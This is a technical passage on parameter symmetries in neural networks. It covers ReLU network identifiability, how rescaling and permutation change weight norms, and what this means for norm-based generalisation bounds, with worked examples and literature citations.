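This works because, under the first two conditions, each unit has its own hyperplane and produces a visible crease there. Any network with the same number of units that computes the same function must therefore put one unit on each hyperplane. The strength of the crease fixes $v_i\lVert a_i\rVert$. Apart from scale and order, only the side on which each unit is active could still differ, and the third condition ensures that switching sides would leave a linear term behind. The example with three units violates the third condition, since $(1,1)+(-1,0)+(0,-1)=0$.

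The running example satisfies all three conditions, so we can list all its equivalents in the architecture with two hidden units. They are $W_1=P\,\mathrm{diag}(c_1,c_2)$ and $W_2=(1/c_1,\,1/c_2)\,P^\top$ with zero biases, for any positive $c_1$ and $c_2$ and either of the two permutations $P$. The conditions fail only on a set of parameters with zero volume, so a shallow network with random weights is identifiable with probability 1.

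Deep ReLU networks are harder to analyse, because an earlier layer bends the creases of the later ones. These bends also help to recover the weights, because they show which crease belongs to the earlier layer. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used them in 2020 to reconstruct networks from their functions, up to rescaling and permutation, assuming that every boundary where a unit switches is visible as a change of slope. In the same year Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that architectures whose layers do not widen from input to output, with at least two units in each layer before the output, have an open set of parameters that can be distinguished from all others in general position. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023), by Elisenda Grigsby, Kathryn Lindsey and David Rolnick, covers architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Hidden symmetries are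 equivalences that rescaling and permutation do not explain. One of the paper's lemmas gives conditions for a network to have none, and Ramakrishnan offers the three-unit example above as a counterexample.

Grillo and Montúfar have since removed most of the restrictions on the architecture. If the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of parameters that are identifiable among all parameters. The functions of such an architecture therefore have as many independent directions of variation as there are parameters, minus one for each hidden unit. For the running example with its biases, this number is $9-2=7$.

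However, an open set can be small, and the "most" in the title of their paper refers to architectures. Hidden symmetries also occur on open sets, so a random deep network can have them with positive probability. Take a unit in the second hidden layer with two incoming weights and a bias. If all three are negative, the unit is dead, and small changes to the weights will not revive it. If the signs are independent coin flips, this happens with probability 1/8. With ten incoming weights, the probability falls to 1/2048. This agrees with experiments by Grigsby and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues summarise in their survey. Networks without hidden symmetries became more common as the input and the layers got wider, and rarer as the depth grew.

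Superfluous units explain the hidden symmetries of tanh networks, but not all of those of ReLU networks. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of ReLU networks that have no removable units but still have continuous families of equivalents beyond rescaling. All equivalent parameters have been described for only a few classes of ReLU networks, including shallow ones. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) does this for parameters in general position in certain three-layer networks with a bottleneck.

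### Symmetries of the whole parameter space

Deng and colleagues approach completeness from another side. They consider a map $T$ that takes every parameter vector of an architecture to an equivalent one, and ask what $T$ can be. Their theorem assumes that every hidden layer has at least two channels, that the set of inputs contains a ball, and that $T$ is quasianalytic. This last condition means that $T$ is smooth and that its Taylor series at any single point determines it everywhere. Polynomials are quasianalytic, for example. A quasianalytic function that is zero on some open set is zero everywhere. Under these assumptions,

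$$T(w)=P\,D(w)\cdot w,$$

where $P$ is one fixed permutation of the channels and $D(w)$ is a positive rescaling whose factors may depend on $w$. No other quasianalytic map of the whole parameter space preserves the function.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is a polynomial as long as no unit switches on or off. Each coefficient is a sum of path products, where a path product is the product of the weights along a path from an input (or a bias) to the output. In the running example the path products are $c\cdot\tfrac1c=1$ and $1\cdot1=1$. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so there are finitely many polynomials, and $T$ can only permute them. Applying $T$ enough times therefore returns every polynomial to itself, and Deng and colleagues deduce that this repeated map leaves every path product unchanged. They show that a function-preserving map with this property must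 be a positive rescaling. The rest of the proof recovers the permutation by comparing where the two networks have creases.

At first sight the cancelling pair contradicts the theorem. Replacing $M$ by $M+1$ preserves the function, and it is neither a rescaling nor a permutation. But this replacement is only available when the two units are copies of each other with opposite outgoing weights, and the theorem is about maps defined everywhere. Suppose we try to extend it by letting $T$ change the outgoing weights of two units from $(v_1,v_2)$ to $(v_1+t,\,v_2-t)$, where $t$ may depend on all the parameters. The output then changes by

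$$t\,\big(\sigma(a_1\cdot x+b_1)-\sigma(a_2\cdot x+b_2)\big).$$

If the two units compute different functions, $t$ must be zero. Pairs of different units fill an open set of the parameter space, so a quasianalytic $t$ must be zero everywhere, including at the cancelling pair. If we instead define $t=1$ at the cancelling pairs and $t=0$ elsewhere, the map preserves every function but is not even continuous.

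The theorem does not cover all smooth maps, either. Let a unit in the second hidden layer have incoming weights and bias $u_1,\dots,u_m$, and let $T$ add to one of its outgoing weights the amount

$$t=\prod_{i=1}^m\varphi(-u_i),\qquad\varphi(s)=\begin{cases}e^{-1/s}&s>0,\\0&s\le0.\end{cases}$$

This $t$ is smooth, and it is positive only when all the $u_i$ are negative. The unit is then dead, so $T$ preserves the function of every network in the architecture, although it is neither a rescaling nor a permutation. The theorem does not cover $T$ because $t$ is zero on an open set but not everywhere. A number computed from the weights can therefore be invariant under every rescaling and permutation but differ between two networks that compute the same function. In the four-unit version of the running example, the sum of the absolute values of the path products is $2+4M$.

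## Which norms change and which do not

Rescaling makes some weights larger and others smaller. A measure that adds up the weights grows when the increase is greater than the decrease, but in a measure that multiplies norms, the two effects may cancel. Each common measure therefore has to be checked separately.

### The sum of squares has no upper limit

Take a ReLU network and a hidden unit with incoming weights $a$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$, where at least one incoming or outgoing weight is not zero. Rescaling this unit by $c>0$ preserves the function and turns the sum of squares of all the weights into

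$$S(c)=K+c^2\big(\lVert a\rVert^2+b^2\big)+\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{c^2},$$

where $K$ is the contribution of the weights that do not belong to the unit. If $a\neq0$, then $S(c)\to\infty$ as $c\to\infty$. If $a=0$, then $v\neq0$, and $S(c)\to\infty$ as $c\to0$. In both cases the Euclidean norm $\sqrt{S(c)}$ exceeds any limit we care to set, which proves that it is unbounded over the equivalent parameters.

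The same holds for every other norm of the parameter vector, because any norm on a finite-dimensional space is at least some positive constant times the largest absolute weight. The assumption about non-zero weights excludes only units whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, and the incoming weights of such a unit can take any values without affecting the output. So every function that a ReLU network with hidden units can compute has parameters with arbitrarily large norm.

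Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, take a single hidden unit, $f(x)=w_2\max(w_1x,0)$, and replace $(w_1,w_2)$ by $(\lambda w_1,w_2/\lambda)$. The divergence they study, between probability distributions over weights, then grows like $\lambda^2$ for the same reason that the sum of squared weights does. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, had earlier rescaled whole layers in this way to change how sharply the training loss curves around a solution.

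### The running example in numbers

The network $f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ has the weights $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(c,1)$ and $W_2=(1/c,\,1)$. Their Frobenius norms are $\sqrt{c^2+1}$ and $\sqrt{1+1/c^2}$, and the product of these norms is $c+1/c$. For $c\ge1$ the spectral norm of $W_1$ is $c$. Since $W_2$ has a single row, its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm.

| Measure | Formula for $c\ge1$ | $c=1$ | $c=100$ |
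|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | $(c+1/c)^2$ | 4 | 10,002 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | $c+1/c$ | 2 | 100.01 |
| Product of spectral norms | $\sqrt{c^2+1}$ | 1.414 | 100.005 |
| Spectral complexity, $M_i=0$ | $\sqrt{c^2+1}\,\big((1+1/c)^{2/3}+1\big)^{3/2}$ | 5.89 | 284.3 |

(It is an accident of this example that the sum of squares is the square of the Frobenius product.)

The product of spectral norms bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, which here is $\sqrt2$, the slope of $f$ where both inputs are positive. The product equals this constant at $c=1$ but is about 71 times the constant at $c=100$, although the slope is still $\sqrt2$. The correction factor in the spectral complexity falls from 4.16 to 2.84, which does little to offset the growth of the product. It falls because one hidden unit now has almost all the weight of the first layer.

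Bartlett and colleagues write the spectral complexity as both $R_{F_{\mathcal A}}$ and $R_{\mathcal A}$, where $F_{\mathcal A}$ is the function that the weights $\mathcal A$ compute. The first notation is misleading because it suggests that the function alone determines the spectral complexity. In the example, the same function has a spectral complexity of 5.89 with one set of weights and 284.3 with another.

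### Measures against transformations

The table below covers networks without biases. Each column shows a transformation that preserves the network's function: the rescalings in ReLU networks, the sign flips in tanh networks, and the invertible matrix in adjacent linear layers. "Changes" means that the measure changes for at least some weights.

| Measure | Permutation | Sign flip | Layer-wise rescaling | Neuron-wise rescaling | Invertible matrix |
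|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | same | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Product of Frobenius norms | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Product of spectral norms | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Spectral complexity, $M_i=0$ | same | same | same | changes | changes |
| Spectral complexity, fixed $M_i\ne0$ | changes | changes | changes | changes | changes |
| Distance from initialisation | changes | changes | changes | changes | changes |
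| The same distance, with the initial weights transformed too | same | same | changes | changes | changes |

**Products under layer-wise rescaling.** A layer-wise rescaling multiplies each matrix $W_l$ by a factor $c_l$, with $c_1c_2\cdots c_L=1$. Since $\lVert c_lW_l\rVert=c_l\lVert W_l\rVert$ for every norm,

$$\prod_{l=1}^L\lVert c_lW_l\rVert=\Big(\prod_{l=1}^Lc_l\Big)\prod_{l=1}^L\lVert W_l\rVert=\prod_{l=1}^L\lVert W_l\rVert.$$

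In the running example at $c=1$, multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 raises the sum of squares from 4 to 200.02 but leaves the Frobenius product at 2. With $M_i=0$, the factor $c_l$ cancels in each ratio in the spectral complexity, so the whole expression stays the same.

This invariance is useful in proofs. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (2017) rescales the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm, the geometric mean of the original norms. The rescaled network has the same losses as the original, so it is enough to prove the theorem for networks whose layers have equal spectral norms. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes the same step and notes that the spectral complexity does not change either.

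Biases can prevent this cancellation. Suppose we treat the output bias $\beta$ of a network with one hidden layer as one more entry of $W_2$, so that it counts towards the norm. Rescaling the hidden layer by $c$ divides the other entries of $W_2$ by $c$ but leaves $\beta$ unchanged. The product of the norms is then at least $c\,\lVert W_1\rVert\,|\beta|$, which grows without bound as $c$ increases if $W_1$ and $\beta$ are not zero. The theorems that use these products usually leave biases out.

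**Products under neuron-wise rescaling.** Rescale only the first unit of a hidden layer by $c$. Its incoming weights become $ca_1$, while the second unit keeps its outgoing weights $v_2$. Both the Frobenius and the spectral norm of a matrix are at least as large as the length of any row or column, so the norms of the two affected matrices satisfy

$$\lVert W_l'\rVert\,\lVert W_{l+1}'\rVert\ \ge\ c\,\lVert a_1\rVert\,\lVert v_2\rVert.$$

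The product over all layers is therefore unbounded if $a_1$ and $v_2$ are not zero and no other weight matrix is zero. This argument works only if there are two units in the same layer. With one unit per hidden layer, neuron-wise and layer-wise rescaling are the same, so in the example of Rouchouse and colleagues the product $|w_1||w_2|$ is the same for every $\lambda$.

The measures based on layer norms in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur et al., 2017) use the squares of these products, so rescaling from $c=1$ to $c=100$ multiplies the Frobenius measure by about 2,500. The path norms in the same paper do not change, because they depend only on products of weights along each path through the network.

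A product of layer norms can be large even when the function is zero. *Brownian Heads for Deep ReLU Representations* (2026) proves that for any positive $s_1$ and $s_2$ there is a network whose first two layers have spectral norms $s_1$ and $s_2$ and whose output is zero for every input. With two hidden units, one such network is

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}s_1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&s_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

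The first hidden unit receives the signal but has no outgoing weight, and the second has an outgoing weight but receives nothing.

**Reference matrices.** With non-zero reference matrices $M_i$, the spectral complexity is small if the trained weights are close to them. For example, if $W_1=W_2=M_1=M_2=I$ with two hidden units, the spectral complexity is 0. Multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 leaves the product of spectral norms at 1, but the ratios in the correction become 1.8 and 18, and the spectral complexity rises to about 24. If we had rescaled the reference matrices in the same way, the spectral complexity would have stayed at 0, because the factor $c_l$ cancels in the ratio of $\lVert c_l(W_l-M_l)\rVert$ to $\lVert c_lW_l\rVert$.

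**Distance from initialisation.** This measure replaces the norm of the weights, $\lVert w\rVert$, with $\lVert w-w_0\rVert$, where $w_0$ is the random weights at the start of training. It can be much smaller than $\lVert w\rVert$. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* reports experiments in which a path norm that measures the distance from initialisation was substantially smaller than the standard path norm.

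However, even reordering the hidden units changes the distance. Let both $w$ and $w_0$ be the weights of the running example at $c=1$, so that the distance is 0. Swapping the two hidden units of the trained network turns $W_1$ into $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$ and leaves $W_2$ unchanged. The distance is now 2, equal to the norm of the weights. Rescaling can increase it without limit, since $\lVert w'-w_0\rVert\ge\lVert w'\rVert-\lVert w_0\rVert$ and, by the proof above, $\lVert w'\rVert$ can be arbitrarily large.

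Applying the same transformation to the initial weights restores the distance for permutations and sign flips. It does not do so for rescalings. If we rescale a unit by $c$ in both networks, its contribution to the squared distance becomes

$$c^2\lVert a-a_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lVert v-v_0\rVert^2}{c^2},$$

where $a_0$ and $v_0$ are its initial weights. As $c$ varies, this again has no upper limit, unless training left both the incoming and the outgoing weights of the unit where they were. Transforming the reference does make the spectral complexity invariant under layer-wise rescaling, because there the distance for each layer is divided by that layer's spectral norm.

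**Linear layers.** When two layers have no activation between them, even the products of norms can grow without any unit being rescaled. Let $W_1=W_2=I$, with two units, and use the shear

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&t\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

to replace $W_1$ by $G$ and $W_2$ by $G^{-1}$. The two layers still return their input. But each matrix now has a squared Frobenius norm of $2+t^2$, so the Frobenius product rises from 2 to 10,002 at $t=100$. The spectral product rises from 1 to almost the same value. The query and key matrices of attention allow the same kind of transformation, so their norms are also unbounded, although no ReLU is involved.

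### Why permutations and sign flips are harmless

A permutation reorders the weights, and a sign flip multiplies some of them by $-1$. Both are orthogonal transformations of the parameter vector, so they preserve its length and the angle between any two such vectors. They also multiply each weight matrix by orthogonal matrices, which preserves its Frobenius and spectral norms. A scaling by $c\ne1$ does not preserve lengths, and because $c$ can be arbitrarily large or small, scaling can take the weights as far from the origin as we like.

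Having infinitely many equivalent parameters is not enough to make a norm arbitrary. The survey by Zhao and colleagues includes activations of the form $\sigma(z)=\varphi(\lVert z\rVert)\,z$, which multiply a layer's whole input vector by a number that depends on the vector's length. Such an activation satisfies $\sigma(Qz)=Q\,\sigma(z)$ for every orthogonal matrix $Q$, so replacing $(W_1,W_2)$ with $(QW_1,W_2Q^{-1})$ preserves the function. The equivalent parameters form a continuous family, and all of them have the same Frobenius and spectral norms.

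The spectral complexity can still change within this family. Its correction adds the lengths of the rows of each matrix, and a rotation can change that sum. For example, the rows of $\mathrm{diag}(1,0)$ have lengths 1 and 0, which add up to 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both rows have length $1/\sqrt2$, and the sum is $\sqrt2$. Whether a transformation is harmless therefore also depends on the norm.

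Shifting weights can make their norm arbitrarily large, just as scaling them can. Many classifiers pass their scores through a softmax, which turns them into probabilities that stay the same if a constant is added to every score. Adding one vector $u$ to every row of the last weight matrix changes all the scores for a given input by the same amount. The probabilities and the margins therefore stay the same, while the norm of the matrix grows without limit as $u$ does. These weights are equivalent only if we count the probabilities, rather than the scores, as the output. Under that definition, even a linear classifier has equivalent weights with arbitrarily large norms.

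Normalisation layers allow scalings that no other layer has to undo. If the loss $\mathcal L$ is the same at $w$ and $\alpha w$ for every $\alpha>0$, then multiplying $w$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the sum of squares by $\alpha^2$ and every product of $L$ layer norms by $\alpha^L$. *Position* (2025), a paper on the fragility of generalisation measures, shows how to arrange this throughout training. Ordinary gradient descent with weight decay follows

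$$w_{t+1}=\rho\,w_t-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(w_t),\qquad\rho=1-\eta\lambda,$$

with learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$. Define $u_t=\rho^{-t}w_t$, which computes the same function as $w_t$. In such a network the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, $\nabla\mathcal L(\alpha w)=\nabla\mathcal L(w)/\alpha$, and substituting this gives

$$u_{t+1}=u_t-\eta\,\rho^{-2t-1}\,\nabla\mathcal L(u_t).$$

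If rescaling a network's weights does not change its output, gradient descent without weight decay and with an exponentially increasing learning rate can pass through the same sequence of functions as gradient descent with weight decay and a constant learning rate. With a constant learning rate of $\eta=0.1$ and weight decay of $\lambda=0.0005$, the weights in the run without weight decay are about 148 times larger than those in the other run after 100,000 steps. Two training runs can thus make the same predictions at every step and end with very different norms.

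### Tanh networks as a test

Tanh networks mostly avoid the unbounded norms that scaling causes in ReLU networks. The equivalents of a minimal tanh network with one hidden layer have the same absolute weights and therefore the same sum of squares.

The exceptions are networks with redundant units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, describes all the equivalents of such networks with one hidden layer. Each kind of redundancy lets some weights grow without changing the function. A unit with a zero outgoing weight can have any incoming weight and bias. If a unit's incoming weight is zero, the output bias can compensate for any change in its outgoing weight. If the incoming weights and biases of two units agree up to a common sign, their outgoing weights can be any size because their contributions can offset each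 other, as in the running example with $M$ and $-M$.

For shallow tanh networks, therefore, either all equivalent parameters have the same Euclidean norm or the norm is unbounded over them. For example, $\tanh(x)+0\cdot\tanh(kx)$ is the same function for every $k$, but the sum of its squared weights is $2+k^2$.

Farrugia-Roberts also proves that the equivalents of a redundant network form a connected set. If at least half of the hidden units are superfluous, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two equivalent networks, and every network along it computes the same function. Since the norm varies continuously along such paths, it takes every value from its minimum upwards.

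Networks with exactly redundant units have zero volume in the parameter space, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that they still matter because training does not select weights at random and may favour such economical solutions. Nearly redundant units are a simpler reason not to dismiss these networks. Because the output of tanh is always between $-1$ and 1, arbitrarily changing the incoming weights of a unit with an outgoing weight of $10^{-9}$ moves the network's output by at most $2\times10^{-9}$. The resulting networks are not exactly equivalent, but no practical test would distinguish them, and their norms can differ by any amount. Networks with such units fill a whole region of the parameter space, even though every one of them may be minimal.

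### Changes of coordinates

The literature uses the word "reparameterisation" in two ways. In *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), reparameterisations are different weights that give the same predictions. Elsewhere the word means a change of coordinates, which describes the same weights by different numbers. *Data-Dependent Path Normalization in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) makes this distinction and studies transformations within one fixed parameter space, as opposed to different mappings from parameters to the same functions.

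A well-known change of coordinates is weight normalisation, which Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. They write the incoming weights of each unit as

$$w=g\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

and train the number $g$ and the vector $v$ instead of $w$. The length of $w$ is $|g|$, whatever $v$ is. The length of $v$ is arbitrary, because $v$ and $10v$ give the same $w$.

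The length of $v$ tends to grow during training. It does not affect the function, so the gradient with respect to $v$ is perpendicular to $v$. By Pythagoras, a step of length $r\lVert v\rVert$ therefore multiplies $\lVert v\rVert$ by $\sqrt{1+r^2}$. If each step were 1% as long as $v$, 10,000 steps would make $v$ about 1.65 times as long. This calculation is exact for plain gradient descent, and Salimans and Kingma found qualitatively the same effect with other optimisers. A norm computed from the stored numbers $g$ and $v$ would be larger after this growth, even if $w$ had returned to where it started.

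This form of weight normalisation replaces $w$ with the pair $(g,v)$. This changes the coordinates and also creates new equivalent parameters, because the pair has one more number per unit than $w$. Requiring $v$ to have length 1 and $g$ to be positive removes these new equivalents and leaves a description similar to polar coordinates for non-zero $w$.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, argue that a change of coordinates need not alter any geometric quantity. Lengths in a space depend on a metric, a positive-definite matrix $G$ that gives a small step $d$ the squared length $d^\top Gd$. With ordinary weights, $G$ is the identity, and people usually leave it out. If a change of coordinates has the matrix of derivatives $J$, the step becomes $Jd$, and the metric has to become $J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}$. The squared length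 is then

$$(Jd)^\top J^{-\top}GJ^{-1}(Jd)=d^\top Gd,$$

the same as before. According to Kristiadi and colleagues, the apparent inconsistencies arise because people transform the coordinates and forget the metric.

Their simplest example multiplies all $d$ parameters by 3. For the loss $\sum_i\theta_i^2$, the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is $2^d$ before the change and $(2/9)^d$ after it. Once the calculation includes the transformed metric, the determinant is $2^d$ in both cases. They also show that the problem occurs in practice, by computing an approximate marginal likelihood, a score for comparing models, for a trained network with ordinary weights and then with weight normalisation. The logarithm of the score was $-212.7$ in one case and $-227.1$ in the other, although the network and its training loss were the same. Transforming every part of the calculation correctly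 removes the discrepancy.

This is a sound answer to the part of Dinh and colleagues' argument that concerns changes of coordinates, but not to the part that concerns rescaling. Kristiadi and colleagues explicitly leave such symmetries to future work. In the running example, the weights have a Euclidean norm of 2 at $c=1$ and 100.01 at $c=100$. In coordinates three times as large, the norms are 6 and 300.03 if we do not transform the metric, and 2 and 100.01 if we do. Transforming the metric removes the factor of 3, but the norm at $c=100$ is still about 50 times the norm at $c=1$. This gap remains because rescaling moves the weights to a different point in parameter space, while a change of coordinates only relabels the points.

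A better metric helps only a little. For non-zero weights, we could measure distances between the logarithms of their absolute values. A rescaling adds $\ln c$ to some logarithms and subtracts it from others, so it shifts every network by the same vector and preserves the distance between any two networks that we rescale together. The distance from initialisation therefore stays the same if we rescale the initial weights too, but the distance to a fixed reference point still grows without limit as $c$ increases.

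Equivalent parameters count as the same point only under a metric that assigns length zero to every step that leaves the function unchanged. Dinh and colleagues note that a metric based on how much the function changes has this property in ReLU networks. Such a metric is not positive definite, so it falls outside the framework of Kristiadi and colleagues, who require every non-zero step to have a positive length.

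## What this does and does not refute

The examples so far support a short argument against judging a network's generalisation by the norm of its weights:

1. The training loss and the expected loss of a network depend only on its input-output function.
2. Equivalent parameters compute the same function.
3. For any one function, the norm is unbounded over the equivalent parameters.
4. Therefore the norm does not determine the generalisation gap.

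According to *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026), a common criticism of bounds evaluated on the weights is that anyone can manipulate them by rescaling the network.

Rescaling also changes the norm continuously, so each function has equivalent parameters with every norm above some threshold. If two functions have different generalisation gaps and $t$ is above both thresholds, then both functions have parameters of norm exactly $t$, so no formula whose only input is the norm can give the right gap for both. The norm cannot rank them either, because we can rescale either network until its norm is the larger one.

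### Where the premises hold

Premise 1 holds for a network that makes predictions with fixed weights, but it fails if the weights are noisy. In the running example, $f(x)=\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)$ with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(c,1)$ and $W_2=(1/c,\,1)$, adding 0.1 to the first outgoing weight changes the output on the input $(3,-2)$ by 0.3 if $c=1$ and by 300 if $c=1000$. Equivalent networks can therefore have very different average losses under noise of a given size, which matters for PAC-Bayes bounds. Premise 1 also does not cover further training. The two networks have different gradients, so after one more step they will usually compute different functions.

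Premise 2 is true by definition, although computers round their results. Multiplying and dividing by powers of two avoids this problem, as long as no number becomes too large or too small for the computer to store.

Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the measure and the architecture. It holds for the sum of squares in every ReLU network with hidden units, and for products of layer norms in most networks with at least two units in a hidden layer. It fails for linear predictors, for minimal tanh networks with one hidden layer, and for path norms under rescaling, so the argument does not apply in these cases.

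The conclusion covers all parameters of an architecture, but training returns only some of them, and among those the norm may still be correlated with the generalisation gap. It also does not cover every number computed from the weights. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) analyses the local real log canonical threshold, which describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal parameters around a solution shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Smooth invertible changes of variables, including rescaling by a fixed factor, do not affect the threshold, so it is the same for equivalent parameters that differ only by rescaling. Muta and Imaizumi use it to bound a covering number for networks near an optimal solution, and the bound does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters. Their theory requires analytic losses, which rules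 out ReLU but allows networks with linear layers.

### Why the bounds are still true

It would be a mistake to conclude that norm-based bounds are false. Suppose a theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every weight vector $w$ satisfies

$$\mathcal E(f_w)-\hat{\mathcal E}(f_w)\ \le\ \beta(w).$$

The inequality then also holds for every equivalent $w'$, with the same left-hand side. So the gap of $f_w$ is at most the smallest $\beta(w')$ over the equivalent parameters. Equivalent parameters with enormous norms do not invalidate the theorem, and those with smaller norms tighten the bound.

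After seeing the data, we can choose the equivalent weights that give the smallest bound only because the theorem holds for all weight vectors at once, as bounds based on Rademacher complexity do.

The same point holds for the classes to which these bounds apply. The class with limit $B$ contains every function that has at least one representation with norm at most $B$. The running example belongs to the class with Euclidean norm at most 2, because its weights at $c=1$ have norm 2. The weights at $c=1000$ have a much larger norm, but they compute the same function, so it is still in the class. In 2015, Neyshabur and colleagues defined the complexity of a function as the infimum of the weight measure over all weights that compute it, and built their classes from that number. The result depends on an arbitrary choice of weights only when someone substitutes the norm of the trained weights for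 the infimum.

### How loose a guarantee can become

Rescaling does show that a valid bound can be uselessly large for a network that generalises well. The running example makes this concrete with a theorem from Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. For ReLU networks with $L$ layers, one output, inputs of norm at most $R$ and layers whose Frobenius norms are at most $M_1,\dots,M_L$, they prove

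$$\mathrm{Rad}(\mathcal F)\ \le\ \frac{R\,\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\prod_{l=1}^LM_l}{\sqrt n}.$$

This result replaced the factor $2^{L-1}$ with one of order $\sqrt L$. The proof still removes one layer at a time and gains a factor of 2 at each step, but these factors now appear inside the logarithm in $\tfrac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\exp(\lambda\,\cdot)$, so they contribute only $\tfrac1\lambda\ln2^L=\tfrac1\lambda L\ln2$. Choosing the best $\lambda$ reduces this term to order $\sqrt L$.

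A layer-wise rescaling can give both layers of the example the same Frobenius norm, so we can treat a limit $k$ on the product as a limit of $\sqrt k$ on each layer. Suppose $n=50{,}000$, $R=1$, $\delta=0.01$, and the loss lies between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz. As in the linear case, we cover all networks with the classes $k=1,2,3,\dots$ and round the product of the trained network's norms up to $k$. The bound on the gap is then

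$$0.0238\,k+\sqrt{\frac{\ln100+\ln(k(k+1))}{100{,}000}}.$$

| $c$ | Product of Frobenius norms | $k$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 10.1 | 11 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 100.01 | 101 | 2.42 |
| 1000 | 1000.001 | 1001 | 23.9 |

The four networks compute the same function and have the same gap, which cannot exceed 1. The bound is vacuous from about $c=41$ and grows without limit as $c$ increases. But someone who computes 23.9 for the last network can rescale it to $c=1$ and guarantee a gap of at most 0.056, without new data or retraining. Rouchouse and colleagues similarly minimise PAC-Bayes bounds over rescalings.

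A bound can also assign different values to the same class of functions when the class is described in different ways. Golowich and colleagues consider the functions $\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x)$ with $\lVert w\rVert\le M$. We can also write these functions as networks of any depth with one unit per layer, as long as the product of the norms is at most $M$. The number of examples needed for learning cannot depend on which description we choose. Yet the factor $\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1$ is 2.2 for one layer and 4.7 for ten, and the older factor $2^{L-1}$ rises from 1 to 512. Comparing equivalent descriptions therefore shows that some of the bound's dependence on depth comes from the proof. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (Sellke, 2023) explains that one can remove the remaining square-root dependence on depth entirely, but the resulting bound decreases more slowly as the sample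 grows.

Choosing the best equivalent parameters does not make a bound accurate in every case. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, call a bound tight if it is close to the true loss with high probability, and uniformly tight if this holds for every training algorithm and every data distribution. They give a simple argument that uniform tightness is too strong a requirement. Let $C$ be a bound that depends only on the learned function and the training set. Consider an algorithm that picks a function with the smallest $C$ among those that fit the training set perfectly. If the labels come from a function $h$ in the class, then $h$ fits too, so the chosen function has a bound, and hence an expected loss, of at most $C(h)$.

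Gastpar and colleagues call a network overparameterised if no algorithm can reliably reach a loss below some $\alpha$ for every function that might have produced the labels. For such a network, there is some $h$ on which the algorithm above has a loss of at least $\alpha$ with appreciable probability, so $C(h)\ge\alpha$. But $h$ itself makes no mistakes, so an algorithm that happened to return $h$ would have an expected loss of zero and a bound of at least $\alpha$.

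The quantitative version of Gastpar and colleagues' result uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a class can give every possible labelling. If the VC dimension is at least twice the number of training examples, every estimate of the expected loss computed from the function and the training set is off by about 1/8 or more for a sizeable share of algorithms and distributions. The estimates may use any property of the function, so removing the dependence on $c$ does not avoid this result. They argue that the result applies to the bounds based on Frobenius and spectral norms when the networks are large, but acknowledge that others may classify those bounds differently. A bound that is always tight requires assumptions about the algorithm or the data.

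### Whether a small norm explains generalisation

Whether rescaling refutes the claim that a network generalises because its weights are small depends on what counts as an explanation. A researcher might still make this claim while accepting that the bounds are true but loose.

The claim still holds if an explanation only has to give a sufficient condition. In the setting above with 50,000 examples, with high probability, every network whose Frobenius norms multiply to at most 2 has a generalisation gap of at most 0.056. This bound is a good reason to expect the network with $c=1$ to generalise.

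A stronger requirement is that the gap would change if we changed what the explanation names and kept everything else fixed. The norm fails this test, because going from $c=1$ to $c=1000$ multiplies the norm by 500 and does not change the gap. A better candidate is the existence of a representation with a small norm, which is a property of the function and accounts equally well for both networks.

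Practitioners use weight decay, which, unlike rescaling, changes the norm and the function together and often improves performance on new data. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether penalising the norm helps in a particular training run from whether a smaller norm goes with better generalisation across many trained networks. A penalty can be useful even if its value at the end of training is a poor guide to the generalisation gap. Cheng and colleagues find that the norm can be informative when all the networks come from stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, but this correlation depends on the training procedure as well as the norm, so it may not hold for networks trained differently.

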